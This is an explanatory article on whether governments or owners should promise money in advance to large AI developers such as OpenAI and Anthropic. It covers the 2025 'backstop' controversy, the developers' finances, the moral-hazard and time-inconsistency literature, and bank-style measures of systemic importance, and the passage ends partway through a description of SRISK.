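# Advance Public and Owner Funding Commitments for Systemically Important AI Developers

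## How the question of advance funding for AI developers arose

An advance funding commitment is a promise, made before any failure, to provide money if stated conditions are met. With deposit insurance, for example, the state promises savers their money back before any particular bank gets into trouble. Since late 2025, US executives, senators and Treasury officials have argued over whether anyone should make a comparable promise for the largest AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. They have mostly argued about OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and to a lesser degree Anthropic, which develops Claude. Both have agreed to buy computing worth many times their yearly revenue, and other companies have borrowed heavily to supply it.

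### How a large AI developer pays its bills

A developer needs data centres, buildings full of specialised chips, to train its models and answer customers' queries. It raises part of the money for them through equity, by selling shares to investors. It never has to repay this money, and shareholders are the first to lose if the company fails. OpenAI closed a funding round in March 2026 with $122 billion in pledges from investors, according to Arab48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس* (2026), and by October the Japanese group SoftBank had invested a total of $64.6 billion for a stake of about 13%.

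Revenue from subscriptions and usage fees covers another part. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, assembled the press reporting on OpenAI's finances in a letter of 28 January to its chief executive, Sam Altman (Senator Warren's office, 2026). OpenAI's revenue had reached $20 billion in 2025 on an annualised basis, which means a shorter period's sales scaled up to a full year. Its spending commitments were roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, or about $175 billion a year. They included $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle.

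These commitments are long leases and purchase contracts, not loans that OpenAI has already drawn. OpenAI owes payment as the supplier delivers the computing. It is unclear how firmly the contracts bind the company. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had spoken of "pulling back on investment" if the company needed to break even, and Warren asked whether she meant deals already signed or only future ones. The whole $1.4 trillion is a fixed obligation only if the signed deals do not allow OpenAI to cut back.

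Suppliers do much of the borrowing. Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, borrow to build data centres and rely on the developer's payments to service the debt. Warren's office, citing the Financial Times, put such borrowing for OpenAI's benefit at almost $100 billion, while OpenAI itself showed comparatively little debt. Some suppliers also invest in the developers that buy from them, and these circular deals matter for judging which developers are systemically important.

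### What insolvency would mean

A company is insolvent if its debts exceed its assets or if it cannot pay its bills as they fall due. A developer with a high valuation and little debt of its own is more likely to become insolvent in the second way, by running out of cash. Warren's office quoted a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's strategy "requires near-constant fundraising to keep the startup alive". If investors stopped buying shares, the company could be unable to pay its computing bills, even while its models remained popular and its revenue was growing.

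In the United States such a company would probably seek court protection under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. Chapter 11 stops most creditors from collecting their debts while the company reorganises or sells itself. With the court's approval, the company can also drop contracts that neither side has finished performing, which leaves the other party with a claim for damages. If it dropped its contract with a supplier such as Oracle or CoreWeave, the supplier would have a data centre without its main tenant and would still have to repay the loan that financed it.

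A model runs only while someone pays for chips and electricity, so a hospital or bank that had built its software on the model could lose the service quickly if the developer became insolvent. The staff who watch for misuse and guard the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to copy the model) also have to be paid. People the model had already harmed would usually rank with ordinary unsecured creditors, behind lenders who hold collateral.

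### Backstops, bailouts and three kinds of payment

A backstop is a promise, public or private, to cover losses or debts that others cannot or will not cover. For example, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, lists up to $118 billion of guarantees in its latest financial disclosures, according to Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*. A bailout is public support that spares a failing company's owners or creditors losses they would otherwise bear. Recapitalisation means putting new equity into a company so that its assets again exceed its debts. It is not a bailout when the existing owners provide that equity with their own money.

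An "advance commitment" is funding promised before a crisis, for any purpose. Congress can bail out companies during a crisis without one, as it did with the banks in 2008. A government could commit today to pay for an orderly closure in which the shareholders lose everything.

Some writers use "bailout" more broadly. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation, tax relief or protection from competition. Covert help can keep a weak company going, but it is not an advance funding commitment because it is not money that becomes payable when a company fails.

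Advance funding can serve different purposes. Solvency support keeps the company itself from failing, through new equity, a loan or a guarantee of its debts. It directly benefits shareholders and lenders, which is why critics say it creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Continuity funding pays for computing, power and essential staff while a court or an official closes the company or finds a buyer. Shareholders can lose their whole investment while hospital software that depends on the company keeps working.

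Compensation goes to outsiders whom the developer's systems have injured. It has a different trigger from the other two, since a profitable developer could cause a disaster costing far more than it could pay, and a developer could run out of cash without having harmed anyone. An official can estimate six months of running costs from the company's accounts, but those accounts are almost no help in estimating the damage a misused model might do. Much of the dispute that began in November 2025 arose because people used the same few words for these different payments, and sometimes for ordinary construction subsidies.

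### The dispute of November 2025

OpenAI had been asking for public support for months before the quarrel broke out. In March 2025 it wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in favour of "[t]ax credits, loans, and other vehicles the US government can direct" towards companies building AI infrastructure. On 27 October it wrote to Michael Kratsios, the office's director, asking the administration and Congress to extend a 35% tax credit for semiconductor manufacturing to AI servers and AI data centres. It separately proposed "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to reduce the risk of expanding American manufacturing, including of the grid components that data centres need. Warren's office later quoted both requests. In the quoted passages, OpenAI asked for help with building, not for money in the event of its insolvency.

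On 5 November Friar gave an interview to the Wall Street Journal. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop' for its massive* gives the fullest account. She said OpenAI was looking for an "ecosystem" of banks, private equity and perhaps government to finance its chips. Asked what government could contribute, she named "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She explained that a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let the borrower take on more debt for each dollar of equity. The interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and Friar answered "Exactly." AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) adds her reason, which was that nobody knows how long an AI data centre will stay useful.

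Friar retracted within hours. She wrote on LinkedIn that "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" that industrial capacity needs both private and public effort. The retraction is hard to reconcile with her "Exactly". She had described a guarantee under which the Treasury would repay lenders if the borrower could not, though she had not asked the government to rescue OpenAI itself. Such a guarantee is an advance commitment in the strict sense. It comes closest to solvency support, because it protects creditors and makes a heavily indebted build-out easier to sustain.

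Altman's remark came out the same day, in a podcast with the economist Tyler Cowen. "I do think the government ends up as the insurer of last resort", he said, because of the size of the economic impact he expected from AI. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* compared the two remarks and said that an average listener might hear a request that the government not let the company fail. Altman's wording doesn't fit that reading well, because an insurer pays for damage, which is closer to compensating for very large losses than to keeping a company solvent. He was also making a forecast, and he named no sum, payer or trigger.

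The next day he wrote on X that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", and argued that public money should not rescue a company that had chosen badly or been beaten by its competitors. He made one exception, for loan guarantees for semiconductor factories in the United States, which OpenAI had discussed and which he distinguished from guarantees for data centres built for private benefit. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout" and that the administration wanted to make permits and power generation easier instead. Sacks left open whether the government would guarantee loans for factories, and who would pay the victims of a catastrophe.

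In a letter to Sacks and Kratsios on 18 November, Warren asked whether officials had prepared any "explicit or implicit backstop" for OpenAI or another AI firm, and when they would use it (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She suspected OpenAI of entangling itself with the economy until the government had "no choice but to step in with public funds". Sacks had not replied by the time she wrote to Altman in January. In that letter, she added that Altman had declined guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres but had not rejected loans and guarantees for the whole industry, which would benefit OpenAI greatly.

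That last point is a fair reading of Altman's statement. Her broader charge, that OpenAI was preparing the way for a bailout, goes beyond the words she quotes. Those words show that OpenAI sought public credit and tax relief to make construction cheaper. The letters do not show whether it also expected a rescue.

### The developers' finances in early December 2026

A year later, Anthropic's figures are the firmest because it has had to publish them. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that revenue for the nine months to 30 September was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. On 19 November Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq and sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). A private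 sale to companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google raised another $26 billion.

The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at nearly $900 billion. At the pace of the first nine months of the year, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $44 billion, so the commitments equal about twenty years of revenue. The comparison is rough, because revenue has grown thirteenfold in a year and the total means little without the payment dates. It does show that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has bought capacity on the assumption of much more growth. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said the company would also like to use debt at some point.

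OpenAI is still private, and the public figures on its losses are older. Warren's office cited a net loss of $13.5 billion for the first half of 2025 and an estimated $11.5 billion for the third quarter alone. At the time, the company expected to lose $40 billion in 2027 and to turn a profit in 2030. Warren's office subtracted OpenAI's projected revenue for 2028 to 2033 from the $1.4 trillion of commitments and got a shortfall of up to $300 billion. This estimate is crude because it leaves out revenue before 2028, which would narrow the gap, and all costs other than the commitments, which would widen it. Forecasts from 2025 also deserve little weight now because the industry's revenue has changed so fast.

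Investors' willingness to keep funding the company is the more current measure, and it has weakened. In November 2026 OpenAI took in $11 billion at the first closing of a round meant to raise $30 billion. The round valued the company at about $1.25 trillion, below the $1.5 trillion it had sought, Arab48 reports. That is still almost 50% above its March valuation of $852 billion, so OpenAI had not lost access to capital.

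Share prices have swung widely. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 and closed its first day just above $97. Technology shares fell sharply the next day, and Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’* put Anthropic's loss since its debut at more than 20%. Nvidia had by then lost $1.5 trillion in market value. That fall is poor evidence of what investors think AI developers can earn, because part of it had causes specific to Nvidia, including the departure of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and reports that regulators were examining its accounting.

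The credit market gives clearer evidence. Bonds of AI companies have been falling since October. A Reuters analysis of 110 of them, in CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*, compared spreads, the extra yield that lenders demand over a safe benchmark. Over three months, the median spread widened by 118 basis points (1.18 percentage points) for data-centre projects and by 18 for the major cloud companies. Spreads widened by 178 basis points on Oracle's bonds and by 557 on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which pushed CoreWeave's yields to around 17.5%. Companies had by then issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026.

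The strain is therefore greatest among the developers' suppliers, and the first large failure could well be a data-centre company. CoreWeave's position also illustrates what Friar had in mind. The company expected to pay 7% to 7.5% on its next loan, secured by Nvidia chips, so good collateral lowered its interest rate by about ten percentage points. A federal guarantee would reduce borrowing costs in much the same way, with taxpayers backing the loan instead of chips.

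### What governments have promised so far

American officials have mostly responded with refusals and reassurance. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government would not act as a "liability shield" for AI developers (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers, not*). A month later, he dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed a "systemic" risk to the economy (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). Leaving liability with the companies does not settle who pays victims once a company's money has run out, and neither statement addresses the cost of keeping services and safeguards running during a wind-down.

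Opponents of a rescue want Congress to formally reject one. Senator Adam Schiff planned a resolution against bailing out "wealthy investors taking speculative bets on the AI boom", according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026), and Casar (2026) drafted a counterpart for the House. Senator Bernie Sanders went further, saying in Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) that if AI companies fail, "Big Tech oligarchs must bail them out, not taxpayers". He was demanding owner funding, but he specified no amount or means of enforcing it.

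On 23 November Nvidia's market value rose by nearly a trillion dollars after President Trump pressed its board to reinstate Huang. Although no public money was involved, the former labour secretary Robert Reich concluded that the government had deemed the company too big to fail. Trump's intervention suggests that a president may act to protect a large AI company whatever his officials have said beforehand, but it gives lenders no enforceable claim. Talk of federal shareholdings, such as the 5% of OpenAI described in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026), is not a promise to cover losses either.

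As of early December 2026, American news coverage shows no sign that the federal government has adopted an advance commitment for AI developers, for any of the three kinds of payment. The closest measure in Congress is a permitting bill that the Senate has passed and the House has not yet voted on. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call it a covert bailout, but even they concede that it contains no explicit language making taxpayers responsible for a rescue. The dispute has been an American one, and it is unconfirmed whether any other government has made such a commitment.

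## Why promise money before a failure, or promise to refuse it

American officials have refused to promise money to AI developers, which is easy to maintain while every large developer can still raise capital. The refusal will start to matter when a developer runs out of cash. If officials are likely to change their minds then, owners and lenders can plan on government money today. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce now is no longer the best one to carry out when the crisis comes.

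### Why a government may break its word

Suppose a developer's disorderly failure would do 100 units of damage to the country, in arbitrary units, and a rescue would cost 60. The government has said it will never rescue anyone, and breaking its word would do another 15 units of damage to its credibility. When the company fails, the total for a rescue is 75, which is less than 100, so the government pays. The owners and lenders can work this out years earlier. They expect a rescue whatever the government announces, so they take more risk than they would if they expected to bear the losses.

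The refusal still has some effect, because it raises the failure cost above which the government would rescue a company from 60 to 75. It therefore prevents rescues when failure would cost between those amounts, but not when it would cost more. To make the refusal hold in the example, the government would have to raise the cost of breaking its word above 40, perhaps through a law that only Congress could undo. Alternatively, it could make failure less damaging by preparing an orderly closure. If closure cost 50 in all, including the money for computing and staff, the government would prefer it to a rescue, and the owners would have no reason to expect a rescue.

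The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the problem its standard form in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government does not want houses built on a flood plain, and it can announce that it will build no dams to protect them. Once the houses stand, however, it will want to protect them, and people who foresee this build anyway. Kydland and Prescott show more generally that a government that picks the best policy afresh at each date can end up with a worse outcome than one bound by a rule, even if it shares the public's aims and makes no mistakes.

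They assume that people correctly foresee what the government will do later. This is a fair assumption about the lenders who finance data centres. It may be less true of founders, whom *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes as unusually optimistic and overconfident. A founder who doesn't expect to fail will care little about what the government would do afterwards, so an expected rescue probably affects behaviour mainly by making it cheaper to borrow.

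### How an expected rescue changes the owners' choice

A company's choice between two projects illustrates moral hazard. The safe project earns 20, while the risky one is equally likely to earn 60 or lose 80. The risky project loses 10 on average, so owners who bear the losses themselves choose the safe one.

If the state absorbs the losses, the owners get 60 half the time and nothing otherwise. The risky project is now worth 30 to them, so they choose it. On average, taxpayers pay 40, four times the 10 that the owners gain by choosing it over the safe project.

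Charging for the promise does not necessarily help. If the government charges a flat fee of 10 whichever project the company picks, the safe project is worth 10 to the owners and the risky one 20, so they still prefer the risky one. A higher flat fee can make matters worse. At 25, the safe project loses money while the risky one is still profitable. If the fee instead equals each project's expected rescue cost, it is zero for the safe project and 40 for the risky one. The projects are then worth 20 and −10, so the owners prefer the safe one. Any fee above 10 on the risky project is enough to change their choice, so officials could underestimate its rescue cost by almost three quarters and the fee would still work.

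Governments have often charged flat fees. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) gives the example of the US programme that promised to cover nuclear operators' liabilities. The programme set each plant's fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by fixed numbers. An operator could lower the fee by designing a smaller plant, but not by running it more carefully.

For AI, Trout proposes a compulsory fee on each large training run, based on the estimated risk of disaster. Developers know more about this risk than the government does and have a reason to understate it. He would therefore survey independent experts as well as developers, and pay respondents for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory this method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, makes honesty the best strategy for anyone who expects most others to be honest. The agency could also leave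 out a developer's own answers when it calculates that developer's fee. Trout accepts that the method needs more empirical testing. His fee would cover disasters, whereas a fee for solvency support would depend on the chance of insolvency. Bond yields give a rough estimate of that chance, though they will be too low if lenders already expect a rescue.

The worked example has so far assumed that owners who "bear the losses" have 80 to lose, but shareholders can lose only what they have put in. If their stake is less than 20, they prefer the risky project even when the state refuses all help, because somebody else bears the rest of the loss. Lenders can protect themselves by demanding collateral or higher interest, but people injured by a model usually have no contract with its developer and so have no such protection. A company in this position is judgment-proof, meaning that it isn't deterred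 by damages a court might order because it couldn't pay them. Refusing a rescue does not solve this problem, but making owners pay more than the first 20 of any loss would, even if the state covered the rest.

Expected help for victims creates a similar problem. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the reduced care that follows when people expect the government to bail out a company or help disaster victims. A developer can gain without receiving any money if the state pays for emergency containment or for relief that the developer would otherwise owe. It gains even before an accident if expecting this help lets it spend less on prevention.

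### When several companies expect to fail together

A government's decision to rescue a company can also depend on how many are failing at once. Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer, in *Too Many to Fail* (2007), modelled two banks and a regulator that cannot commit itself in advance. If one bank fails, the other can buy its assets and run them well. If both fail, only outsiders can buy the assets, and the model assumes outsiders would run them worse. The regulator therefore rescues banks that fail together but not a bank that fails alone. The banks foresee this and make similar investments, which makes a joint failure more likely.

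Applied to AI, this suggests that a surviving rival or cloud company could take over one failed developer without public money, and that the pressure for a rescue would come if several failed at once. AI developers make similar bets, but they have ordinary commercial reasons for them, so the similarity alone is not evidence that they are counting on a rescue.

Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole's *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012) examines support that reaches everyone at once, such as a cut in interest rates. Because such support is costly and hard to target, a government will not use it for a few companies in trouble, but will if most companies have borrowed short-term to finance long-term investments. Each company therefore has more reason to borrow this way when the others do, and a cautious company gives up profit without making the rescue any less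 likely. Industry-wide loan guarantees for AI infrastructure, which Warren suspected OpenAI of wanting, would resemble such support more than a rescue of OpenAI alone would.

Economists disagree about whether bailouts can ever do more good than harm. In *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (2016), V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe start with efficient private markets in which investors use the threat of a costly bankruptcy to discipline managers. A well-meaning government that cannot commit to staying out steps in to avoid that cost, which weakens the discipline and makes the markets inefficient. Powers to close companies in an orderly way help, but in their model the government also has to limit companies' debt and tax their size.

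Javier Bianchi's *Efficient Bailouts?* (2016) models an economy in which companies cannot borrow enough during a crisis. Public support makes the recession milder, but the expectation of support encourages companies to take more risk. Bianchi finds that this increase in risk-taking is limited if the government helps companies broadly and only in a systemic crisis. If it targets individual companies in trouble, the economy becomes much more prone to crises.

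The two views differ on whether private credit would work properly without the state. A rescue of one named developer looks bad on either view. Bianchi's more favourable result seems to depend on no single company being able to cause the crisis that triggers the support, and a very large developer might be able to.

### Four policies compared

A government can promise to pay and charge for the promise, promise to refuse, keep its intentions deliberately vague, or have no policy. In the worked example, the safe project is always worth 20 to the owners, while the value of the risky one depends on how likely they think a rescue is.

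| Policy | Chance of rescue, as owners see it | Value of the risky project to owners | Project they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to pay, with a risk-based fee of 40 | 100% | −10 | Safe |
| Commitment to refuse, believed | 0% | −10 | Safe |
| Commitment to refuse, not believed | 100% | 30 | Risky |
| Deliberate ambiguity, owners doubtful | 50% | 10 | Safe |
| Deliberate ambiguity, owners confident | 90% | 26 | Risky |
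| No policy | Whatever they guess | Between −10 and 30 | Risky if they guess above 75% |

Ambiguity works in this example as long as the owners put the chance of a rescue below 75%. The threshold depends on how attractive the safe project is. If it earned only 5, owners would switch to the risky one once they thought a rescue more than 37.5% likely. Ambiguity also works only if outsiders can't deduce the government's interests. Owners who know that failure costs 100 and a rescue 60 will be fairly sure that the government would rescue them.

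Developers can also try to raise the perceived chance of a rescue. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI gains more from the impression that the state would save it than from an actual bailout. The impression reassures investors in risky data-centre deals. It also gives OpenAI an argument for favourable policy, since a government that withdrew its support might be blamed for a market crash. Every large deal gives another company or foreign government an interest in OpenAI's survival. Leicht therefore regards Friar's "backstop" remark as a setback, because it led the White House to rule out a bailout and so removed "much helpful ambiguity".

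On 24 November 2025, less than three weeks after writing that there would be "no federal bailout", Sacks wrote that a reversal in AI investment "would risk recession" and that "We can't afford to go backwards." He did not promise money, but a lender could reasonably have taken the second statement as a reason to doubt the first.

Having no policy looks like deliberate ambiguity from outside, but it leaves officials less prepared. An ambiguous government can secretly plan an orderly closure, while one with no policy has to improvise, often by choosing a general rescue because it is quickest. A priced commitment avoids the guessing and raises money beforehand, but a government under pressure from the industry may well set the fee too low. Trout notes that federal flood insurance has had trouble with pricing and that the federal terrorism insurance programme charges roughly flat rates, and only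 after an attack. An underpriced commitment would be worse than a vague one, because it would remove the owners' doubt without making them pay for the risk.

### The case for refusing

The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* is the most detailed case for refusal. Its author, Matthew Scherer, also co-wrote the article on the permitting bill. His central claim is that AI developers can go through ordinary bankruptcy because, unlike banks, they do not hold the deposits people use to pay their bills. If a bankruptcy court froze a large bank's assets for months, other people could not get their money. A developer that is merely short of cash could use Chapter 11. Scherer also argues that a developer's failure would not destroy jobs on the scale of the car industry. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees when he wrote, compared with 242,000 at General Motors in 2008.

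Scherer also doubts that a bailout would work. AI chips last less than a decade and lose value as soon as better ones appear, so a rescued company might need a second rescue within a few years. Congress bailed out the airlines after the September 2001 attacks, and in the following years nearly all the major ones went bankrupt, sold themselves to a rival, or both. Each rescue also strengthens the expectation of another. Scherer would instead spend public money on people harmed by a crash, including workers, retirees, electricity customers and insurance policyholders.

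Scherer's claim in early 2026 that generative AI had shown no clear economic value is harder to maintain after Anthropic's growth this year. His argument about moral hazard does not depend on that claim, but his confidence in ordinary bankruptcy partly does, because a sudden interruption does more harm when more businesses rely on the models.

The best reply to Scherer comes from his own history of bailouts. When General Motors and Chrysler went through Chapter 11 in 2009, the government lent them money to keep operating, and they came out within weeks. Public support for the two companies totaled $80 billion. Court protection does not cover a company's running costs. Private lenders often finance bankrupt companies, but after an AI crash they might not want to lend to an AI developer. Scherer would also stop the technology giants from buying failed developers cheaply. There are good competition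 reasons for this, but it would exclude the buyers best able to keep the models running without public money. His case is therefore convincing against solvency support but much less convincing against continuity funding.

In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, West (2026), co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, urged the Senate Banking Committee in June to stop a bailout that was "arguably already underway". She argued that developers had shown they were willing to take risks that the public would bear, and that off-balance-sheet borrowing made those risks hard to see. The institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists the measures involved, including federal investment in AI companies, tax credits for data centres, help with foreign sales, and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to power Microsoft's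 data centres. Its *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes that the government start by repealing or reducing tax incentives and subsidies for AI companies and data-centre speculators.

AI Now defines a bailout as support given to prevent a company's or industry's collapse, and most of these measures don't fit that definition well. They help companies that are growing, and repealing them would not settle what the government would do if one of those companies failed. AI Now's point about the indirect effect is stronger. Subsidies that encourage more borrowing and construction make a later failure more costly, which makes it harder for a government to keep a promise to refuse a bailout.

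### Would a refusal hold?

Trout thinks it would not. Governments, he argues, cannot credibly commit themselves to withhold either a bailout from a critical sector or relief from the victims of a major disaster. He concludes that they should make the promise explicit and charge for it. (By the time of his 2025 paper he worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he says the company did not fund the research.)

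The financial crisis of 2008 supports his argument. After the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March caused a political backlash, regulators let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt on 15 September. Investors lost confidence in the insurer AIG almost immediately. Having seen the consequences of refusing a rescue, the government abandoned that policy within days, and the Federal Reserve bailed out AIG at a cost the Open Markets Institute puts at more than $270 billion in today's money.

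Silicon Valley Bank is a more awkward case for those who want governments to promise to refuse money. Federal deposit insurance stops at $250,000 per account, and nearly 90% of the bank's deposits were above that limit when it failed on 10 March 2023. Two days later, after its customers had pressed the government, regulators guaranteed all the deposits. Scherer considers the guarantee unjustified because he sees no real risk that the failure would have spread. If he is right, regulators abandoned a published limit because of lobbying alone. Lobbying by a large AI developer and its suppliers could be at least as strong, which suggests that the refusal he wants would be hard to keep.

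A government could also keep a promise to refuse developers money and still help them by letting them merge. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Scherer recalls that regulators let struggling airlines merge after the 2001 bailout proved insufficient, and he considers this a covert bailout.

The best reply to Trout is that a government may not want to rescue a developer. Leicht notes that large AI companies employ few people, many of them in California, which is not a swing state in presidential elections. AI is unpopular, and a bailout would be even less popular. A crash would weaken the claim that AI is strategically vital, because people would ask why such an important technology had missed its revenue targets. Much of the promised investment has also not been spent yet, and other companies could use the existing data centres. Leicht wrote when OpenAI was worth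 $500 billion, and the sums at stake have since more than doubled, but most of his reasons still apply.

Trout concedes that a serious AI accident might lead to a regulatory backlash instead of a bailout. He briefly examines the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and concludes that the government gave the companies responsible little lasting help, though they did rely on its emergency services and funds.

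His claim is more persuasive about victims than about companies. A government is unlikely to deny help to thousands of injured people just because it once said the developer was liable. Governments have let large companies fail, and they can do so more easily if services continue and victims are looked after. Promising to pay for continuity or compensation can make a promise to refuse solvency support more believable, because it removes the main reasons to break that promise.

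### Financial distress and safety work

Another argument for keeping developers solvent is that a company short of cash might cut the staff who test its models for dangerous abilities or guard the model weights, since this work brings in little immediate revenue. Supporting the company early would then protect the public as well as the shareholders.

Trout draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric (2017) that shows when this should happen. Owners whose company becomes insolvent lose its future profits as well as its assets, so they want it to survive. If damages claims are the main threat to its survival, they spend heavily on care, sometimes more than a company rich enough to pay any claim would. If poor profits are the main threat, they spend too little, because every dollar spent on care brings insolvency closer. They spend even less than they would if they were merely judgment-proof.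 Trout thinks leading AI developers are closer to the second case, because they have more to fear from competitors than from rare disasters.

Evans and Gilpatric were thinking of pollution, which harms people who are not customers. Preventing accidents that affect customers, by contrast, improves the product, which may then sell for more. A distressed developer would therefore have good reason to keep correcting the errors its customers notice and to spend less on preventing rare harms to everyone else. Evans and Gilpatric also assume that profits cluster around one likely value. But a company that depends entirely on a new product may face either great success or ruin, and the care it takes can then rise and fall irregularly with its wealth.

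Airlines provide the best-known evidence. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) compared the finances and safety records of 35 large scheduled passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had higher rates of accidents and incidents, and the link was stronger among smaller carriers. This is a correlation, and bad management could contribute to both low profits and accidents. Trout cites Rose and a workplace safety study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe (2003), and adds that tight budgets and poor access to credit could produce the same pattern as the survival motive.

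Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw come closer to showing cause and effect in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016). They found that injury rates at American companies rose with debt and when cash flow unexpectedly dropped, and fell when cash flow unexpectedly rose. Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios (2013) found that airlines' service quality, measured partly by how often they mishandled baggage, fell during financial distress but improved again in bankruptcy.

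The studies make it plausible that a developer short of money would spend less on safety, but they do not show how much less. Aviation regulators can ground an airline that cuts maintenance, which limits how much a distressed carrier can cut, and few regulators have comparable power over an AI developer. On the other hand, Rose found that the link between finances and safety was weaker among larger airlines, which the biggest developers more closely resemble. Airline incidents and workplace injuries are also common enough to count, while statistics may show no warning before an AI catastrophe.

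Even a large effect would be a weak argument for a general rescue, because the rescued company could spend the money on new chips. A guarantee that also covered damages would remove the one threat that makes owners more careful in Evans and Gilpatric's model. Money reserved for security, monitoring and safety staff would address the problem more directly. Phillips and Sertsios's result suggests that this money should be available while the company is struggling but not yet bankrupt, because that is when quality fell most.

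## Deciding which developers are systemically important

A government that promises continuity money, or wants people to believe it will refuse a rescue, must specify which companies it means. A systemically important developer is one whose failure would seriously harm the wider economy, the financial system or essential services. A high market value is not enough, because shareholders can lose a lot of money without much harm to anyone else. Bank supervisors have worked on the same problem for banks since the 2008 crisis. Their methods are the natural starting point, though only some parts suit AI developers.

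### How supervisors score banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which central banks and regulators agree international standards, scores the world's largest banks in five equally weighted categories. For each indicator, such as the payments a bank processes, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for all banks in the sample and express the share in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A bank with 2% of the total on every indicator therefore scores 200. A bank that scores 130 or more counts as globally systemically important and must fund itself with extra equity, starting at 1% of its risk-weighted assets and rising with its score. Supervisors can also add a bank that scores below 130 if they think its score understates its importance.

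The table adapts the five categories to AI developers. The last two columns are suggestions, not an official standard.

| Category | What supervisors measure at a bank | What they could measure at a developer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, including some off the balance sheet | Debt and computing commitments | Some contracts may allow the developer to cut back |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial companies; securities issued | Suppliers' debt that depends on the developer's payments; stakes held by suppliers | Suppliers rarely break down their debt by customer |
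| Substitutability | Payments, custody of assets, underwriting and trading | Essential users who could not switch to another model within days | Only the users know, and many have not tested it |
| Complexity | Private derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale | Guarantees, cross-shareholdings and separate companies that own data centres | Much of this sits outside the developer's own accounts |
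| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims and liabilities | Foreign data centres, lenders and customers | A US court may not control assets abroad |

A supervisor who copied the Basel arithmetic along with the categories would get misleading results. Each score is a share of the sample's total, so five developers would average 2,000 whatever the companies are like, and probably all five would pass the threshold of 130. Shares work for banks because nobody doubts that the banking system as a whole matters, but whether AI developers as a group matter in the same way is disputed. The threshold for developers would have to be an absolute amount, such as the dollars of supplier debt that depend on one developer or the number of hospitals that would lose software if it failed.

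Averaging the categories can also hide how hard a developer is to replace. Suppose developer A has 60% of the essential users who cannot switch and 10% of the total in each other category, while developer B has 20% of everything. Both average 20%, though A's failure would interrupt far more services. Basel also caps the substitutability category at 500 basis points, or 5%, before averaging. The cap lowers A's average to 9% and B's to 17%, so A scores about half as high as B even though it is harder to replace.

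A separate test for each kind of payment would make more sense. Supplier debt matters for solvency support, and users who cannot switch matter for continuity funding. Neither is a good guide to who might need compensation, since a developer with few customers and little debt could still release a dangerous model.

### Measuring a capital shortfall

Economists also use a measure based on market prices. Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle's *SRISK* (2017) estimates how much new equity a financial company would need after a severe fall in the stock market:

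SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × W × (1 − LRMES)

D is the book value of the company's debt and W is the market value of its equity today. LRMES, the long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the fraction of that equity value the company would probably lose in the crisis. The crisis is often defined as a 40% fall in the market over six months. The symbol k is the minimum ratio of equity to total assets, usually 8% for American companies.

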